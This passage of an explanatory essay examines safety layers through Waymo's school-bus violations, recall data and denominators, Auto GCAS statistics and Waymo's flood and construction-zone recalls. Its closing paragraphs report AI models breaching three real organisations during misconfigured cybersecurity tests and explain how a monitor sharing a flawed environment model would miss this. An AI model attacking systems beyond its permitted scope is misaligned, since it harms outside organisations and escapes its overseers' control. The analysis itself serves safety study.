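On 12 January 2026, a different fault led to another violation. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened. An empty Waymo car was driving through Austin, Texas, in clear daylight when it approached an oncoming school bus that had stopped to pick up pupils. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out.

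1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car's software sent a question to a remote worker: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus.
5. The remote worker, in Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and a car behind it followed.

This was a grounding failure in which a person, rather than a sensor, supplied the wrong reading. Both earlier formulas for the school-bus rule forbid driving past a bus whose lights are already flashing. But a safety layer that accepted the worker's answer would have set *flashing* to false, and either formula would then have allowed the car to go. The November update corrected a priority, and there is no reason to expect it to correct a remote worker's mistake. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker answered "No".

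The designer of such a system has to decide how much one answer can change. Suppose the car's software puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and remote workers overlook active signals one time in 50 but never report inactive signals as active. Out of 1,000 such questions, the signals are active in 900, and workers wrongly answer "No" to 18 of those. They correctly answer "No" to the other 100. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is therefore still 18/118, or about 15%.

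A stricter system could send the question to a second worker whenever the first worker's answer contradicts the car's own estimate. This would help less if both workers saw the same unclear picture, because their errors would be related. Never allowing a worker to overrule a warning would prevent mistaken overrides, but a car might wait indefinitely beside a parked bus with no children around.

Austin's school district had already asked Waymo in November 2025 to stop operating during the hours when pupils get on and off buses. A program could enforce this rule with a clock and a map, without recognising a bus or its lights. But it would also end all service at those times, much as Pac-Man lost access to food when the supervisor banned whole regions of the maze. Waymo declined, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*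 (2025).

### Whether the fix worked

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. In late January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported "at least four" since the update. The figures may differ because the update took 12 days to reach every car, so the count depends on the start date chosen.

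The causes are also uncertain. In its recall report, Waymo attributes 12 citations, all before 15 November, to the wrong priority. But Austin alone had counted 20 citations by 1 December, so at least eight of these must have had another cause, or Waymo had not connected them to the defect.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. It said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when every affected car had the new software, but it did not publish the numbers. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In the same article, Waymo said that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

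NHTSA's statement shows that violations continued, but the rate could have fallen. The first event that Waymo linked to the defect occurred only eight weeks before the end of the update, while the period from the end of the update to the query includes roughly 40 weeks of school. If there were 30 incidents in the first period and 40 in the second, most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly number had fallen from about four to one. A change in the number of cars on the road would also affect the comparison.

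Waymo's reply has a similar gap, because a violation does not always lead to a citation. The first event in its recall report produced none, and the company found it through its own monitoring. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A long period without citations would be good news if the cars had met many loading buses and somebody had recorded what they did, but the statement includes no figures on either.

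### Counts and rates

The Air Force halted its Auto GCAS programme in the 1990s because of a study of accident data. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision and found that the study "did not have denominators and was not usable", as he told Shapiro. He obtained the number of hours flown and analysed the accidents again. He concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults. His analysis helped persuade the Air Force to install the system.

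Percentages can also be hard to compare when sources don't state the denominator. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses to flying into terrain, while the laboratory's article on the congressional report attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to ground collisions. Both attribute 75% of pilot deaths to such crashes. The first figure may cover more types of aircraft, or the second may include more types of crash, but neither page explains the difference.

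The most useful denominator would be the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus with active signals. NHTSA's first report gives only total driving, about two million miles a week, which includes motorways, nights and weekends. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News in January 2026 that the cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and performed better around school buses than human drivers.

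"Thousands" of encounters a week could mean very different violation rates. By early December 2025, school districts had reported 20 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Over a 15-week term, that would be one violation in about 1,150 encounters if the cars met 2,000 buses a week, or one in about 5,200 if they met 9,000. Both estimates may be far off, because many of the encounters may have involved buses that were just driving along, and the reported violations may be only a fraction of the total. The bus in the January case had cameras that film cars passing its stop arms, and a district without such cameras would presumably report fewer incidents.

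The comparison with people has the same problem. Peña cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, before the district reduced the number, but human drivers meet far more buses than Waymo's cars do. A comparison might well favour Waymo, since at least four other cars passed the bus without stopping in January while the Waymo car waited. But it would require the rate of violations per encounter for both groups, measured on the same streets with the same cameras.

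Even a low accident rate would not show how much a safety layer contributed. Waymo's cars, for example, differ from human drivers in their sensors, routes and speed as well as their rules. Auto GCAS's contribution is easier to judge because the system does nothing until its final manoeuvre, and a recording can show whether the pilot or the system pulled the jet up. Judging a layer that checks every action would require a log of what the agent proposed, what the layer changed and what happened next, along with a way to estimate what would have happened without the change.

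### Conditions missing from the model

Two other Waymo recalls concern places where a car should not have been. In one from 2026, NHTSA warned that the software could let a car enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted motorway driving while it worked on a remedy.

The other recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when a car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 miles per hour. According to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*, Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles in May, tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. It had expected to repair the software without interrupting the service. Then two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and it suspended operations in Dallas and five other cities.

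In both cases, the company temporarily kept the cars away from conditions that the software handled badly. This resembles Koopman and colleagues' proposal to divide the road environment into regions, each with its own limits. The approach works only if the operator can tell in advance where those conditions are. An operator can use a map to exclude every motorway, but floodwater may rise between weather reports.

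Tests of AI agents also rely on assumptions about what the agents can reach. A cybersecurity evaluation, for example, is safe only if the systems that the model can attack belong to the test. On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

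A formal rule would not have helped if it had relied on the same assumption. Suppose the rule is "never attack a system outside the test", and the environment model contains only test systems. Every action satisfies the rule, because the model has nothing outside the test to attack. A verifier would approve any plan, and a monitor using the same list of systems would report no violation. To find the mistake, somebody would have to check the real network connections against the model before the evaluation began.
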